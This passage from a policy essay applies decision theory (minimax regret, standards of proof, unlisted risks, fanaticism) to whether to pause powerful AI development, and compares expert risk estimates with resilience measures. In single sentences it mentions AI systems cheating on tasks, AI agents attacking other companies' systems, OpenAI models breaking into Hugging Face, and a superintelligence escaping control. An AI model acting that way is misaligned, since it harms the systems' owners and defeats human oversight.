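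Tetenov separates the regret from adopting a worse treatment from the regret of rejecting a better one. Each is the size of the loss multiplied by the chance of making that mistake. The decision-maker chooses the standard of proof that minimizes

max(K × R₁, R₂)

where R₁ is the largest regret from wrongly adopting, R₂ is the largest regret from wrongly rejecting, and K is the extra weight on wrongly adopting. If K is 1, the regulator should approve any drug that did better than the old one in the trial, by however little. A 5 percent test makes sense only if K is about 102, and a 1 percent test only if K is about 970.

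The weight is so large because the test rejects better drugs much more often than it approves worse ones. If the standard error of the trial's estimate is one unit, a 5 percent test limits the expected loss from approving a worse drug to about 0.008 units, but the expected loss from rejecting a better one can reach 0.84 units. A simpler calculation in Tetenov (2017), *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, gives a weight of only 19, but it treats all errors as equally bad, whether the drug is slightly harmful or deadly.

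Manski's *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) describes the harm this caution can do with a trial of 145 patients in each group. Choosing whichever treatment did better in the trial loses at most about 1 successful outcome per 100 patients on average, while using the 5 percent test can lose 5. The test's largest loss occurs when a treatment helps 8 more patients in every 100 than the alternative, and the test rejects that treatment about 60 percent of the time.

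Now suppose the new treatment is a two-year pause that can't backfire. Someone who demands proof of harm to the same standard gives 102 times as much weight to a loss from a needless pause as to an equal loss from a catastrophe that a pause would have prevented. This raises the pause's largest regret from 2 units to 204, more than the 100 units for no restriction. Any weight above 50 would also reverse the result.

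If we replace the new treatment with the release of a powerful AI system, demanding proof of safety puts the extra weight on the catastrophe, which then counts for 10,200 units against 2. The analogy with drug trials is loose, because nobody can run a randomized trial of an AI catastrophe. But anyone who insists on either kind of proof should be able to explain why one mistake deserves so much more weight than its size alone would give it.

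Maximin is even stricter. As Tetenov notes, it would never allow a new treatment, because an unfamiliar drug might always turn out worse than the familiar one. Applied to AI, maximin blocks powerful AI if the familiar option is a world without it, but blocks restrictions if the familiar option is unrestricted development.

A better defense of strict tests, from Tetenov, is that they discourage companies from submitting bad products. If a trial costs c and approval is worth b, a company that knows its drug is no better than the old one won't run the trial unless its chance of passing by luck is above c/b. For an average drug, with a trial costing $119 million and approval worth $802 million, c/b is about 15 percent, so a test is strict enough if it keeps the chance of passing by luck to that level. An AI model probably needs a much stricter test, since testing a model costs little compared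 with what its release can earn. Even then, the test would only discourage a company from submitting a dangerous model, which could already do harm inside the company.

A regulator can also put off the decision. Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, replace the fixed 5 percent standard with a choice among adopting a policy, rejecting it and collecting more evidence. The standard for deciding immediately then depends on the cost and precision of another study. They reanalyzed 42 evaluations of cash payments to poor households and found that, for a $10 million program, another $500,000 study would be worthwhile in only three cases. They leave out the benefits people lose while waiting, which they consider small for such programs but which are the main drawback of waiting in the case of AI.

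### Dangers that nobody has listed

The rules so far assume that the table includes every possible future. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) drops that assumption. It gives each future a degree of membership in the table, from 0 for impossible to 1 for fully possible. These degrees don't have to add up to 1, so they are not probabilities. To apply minimax regret, the decision-maker multiplies the regret in each future by that future's degree of membership.

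Weighting the regrets can break the tie between the pause and no restriction. If someone considers future C fully possible and gives future E a membership of 0.5, the largest weighted regret is 50 units for the pause and 100 for no restriction. So the choice again depends on whether the pause is more likely to prevent a catastrophe or to cause one, but people don't have to express that judgment as a pair of probabilities.

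The same method doesn't work for maximin. If all the payoffs are positive, an impossible future gets a weighted payoff of zero, which makes it the worst case for every option.

Dominitz and Manski also add a residual future for "unknown unknowns", possibilities nobody has described. The payoffs there are unknowable, but a decision-maker might be willing to assume limits on how much better one policy would do than another. They show that the precautionary principle follows if the cautious policy does at least as well as the risky one in the residual future, and by enough to outweigh any disadvantage in the listed futures.

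For example, the one-sided pause described earlier loses 2.87 units in the listed futures. Suppose the residual future has a weight of 0.05 and the pause would do at least 60 units better there than no restriction. That adds at least 0.05 × 60 = 3 units, so the government should pause. But if the pause might do anything from 60 units worse to 60 units better, the weighted sum doesn't rank the two policies.

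Dominitz and Manski apply this to climate policy, where cutting emissions quickly is plausibly the safe option. For AI, the safe option is harder to identify. A system far more capable than any before it could do terrible things its developers didn't expect, but a pause could also have unexpected effects, since nobody has ever paused an industry of this size. AI might also bring good surprises, such as cures nobody had thought to look for. The precautionary principle therefore supports a pause only for someone who expects worse surprises from building AI than from delaying it. That expectation is easier to justify for a superintelligent system than for a slightly better chatbot.

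### Tiny probabilities and actual estimates

In the 17th century, Blaise Pascal argued that belief in God is a good bet however unlikely God's existence is, because the possible reward is infinite. Critics of precaution say that fear of an AI catastrophe can lead to the same kind of reasoning. If the loss is vast enough, even a tiny chance of preventing it outweighs everything else people care about, an implication philosophers call fanaticism.

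With AI, a vast loss doesn't even produce a clear recommendation. If a catastrophe were a million times worse, the margin by which the chance of future C has to exceed that of future E would shrink from 0.93 percentage points to about one in 100 million, which is too small for anyone to judge. If a catastrophe were infinitely bad, both policies would have an infinite expected loss, so nobody could compare them. Pascal's wager has a similar problem, since some other god might punish people for believing in the wrong one.

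Price answered a similar objection by saying that the probabilities are far from tiny. The next table collects the main estimates. Its last column gives the share of the risk that a two-year pause would have to avert to be worthwhile. The calculation uses the payoffs from the table of futures, leaves out backfires and keeps the same ratio between futures A and B.

| Whose estimate | Risk of catastrophe | Share the pause must avert |
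|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Under 0.01% | Averting all of it is not enough |
| Professional-standard forecasters | 0.38% | Averting all of it is not enough |
| Median AI researcher in surveys Gan cites | 5% to 10% | 9% to 21% |
| Amodei | 10% to 25% | 2% to 9% |
| AI Futures Project, at full speed | 75% | None |
| Yudkowsky | Over 95% | None |

In the last two rows, the pause is worthwhile even if it prevents nothing, because two more years of ordinary life are worth more than the small chance of getting AI's benefits two years earlier.

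The highest estimate is more than 9,000 times the lowest, partly because some estimates cover only extinction, while others include any permanent loss of control. Many of the figures are also old. In 2024, Tokson relied on a survey in which, he said, a majority of experts put the risk of extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or more. The medians that Gan cites suggest that he overstated the share, but few researchers then had seen AI agents attack other companies' systems on their own.

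Tokson argues that experts have a basis for these numbers. They can separately estimate the chance that someone builds a superintelligent system, the chance that its goals conflict with people's, and the chance that it would then wipe people out, and multiply the three. Each step has partial precedents, such as AI that beats people at chess, AI that cheats on its tasks, and animals that drive other species extinct. The method helps people find where they disagree, but small differences grow when multiplied. If each chance is between 20 and 80 percent, the product is between 0.8 and 51 percent.

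Most of the estimates of the overall danger are too high to count as the tiny probabilities that Pascal's critics object to relying on, but they don't justify every policy against it. If the risk is 10 percent and a rule would lower it by one part in a billion, supporting the rule because the stakes are so high still means relying on a tiny probability.

### Measures that help in every future

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer policies that don't depend on such estimates. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to transform society over decades and advise policymakers to "improve resilience, promote diffusion." Resilience is society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents, for instance by fixing insecure software faster or screening orders for synthetic DNA. Diffusion is the spread of useful AI through the economy. Both would help even if AI proved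 no more dangerous than earlier technologies.

They also warn that drastic measures meant to control superintelligence will make things worse if AI turns out to be normal. For example, restricting powerful models to a few companies would concentrate power and leave fewer people able to use AI for defense. Their May 2026 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, responds to a critic who agrees that AI's economic effects look normal so far but thinks its dangers justify limits on what companies may release.

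The blogger Stephen Downes, who disagrees with the essay, quotes its claim that extraordinary interventions tend to restrict activity because of anticipated harm, limit the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypass normal processes of governance. A pause that a legislature passed after a full debate would not bypass those processes. It is also less clear than it was in May that a pause would respond only to anticipated harm, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. That harm was real, though far smaller than the catastrophe a pause is meant to prevent.

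Suppose a set of resilience measures loses 0.1 units in every future, never backfires, and prevents one in ten catastrophes in future C. Its expected value is 0.06 × 10 − 0.1 = 0.5 units. That is much better than the one-sided pause, which loses 2.87 units, but about half as good as the two-year pause in the table of futures. To match the two-year pause, the measures would have to prevent about one in five catastrophes in future C.

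The main objection to relying on resilience is that it may be too weak in the futures that matter most. With these numbers, its largest regret is about 90 units, because nine in ten of the avertable catastrophes still happen. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be closer to right than wrong about the job market in 2035, but argues that the important question is whether AI might be more transformative than any earlier technology. Better software security would help against criminals who use AI, but might do little against a superintelligent system that had escaped control. Another problem, which Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, is that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience.

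LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, wants governments to preserve their options by preparing for a broad range of scenarios. It assumes a real possibility that, within ten years, AI will transform society as much as the industrial revolution did. That is sooner than Narayanan expects. *Radical Optionality* adds that delaying action has its own risks, even though uncertainty makes delay tempting.

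A government could combine the resilience measures in the example with the triggered pause, which would cut the largest regret from about 20 units to about 18. Most of the protection would come from the trigger. The 10 percent false alarm rate applies only if AI becomes powerful. In future A, where AI stalls, the alarm never goes off, so the package would lose only 0.12 units: 0.1 from the resilience measures and 0.02 from running the tests.
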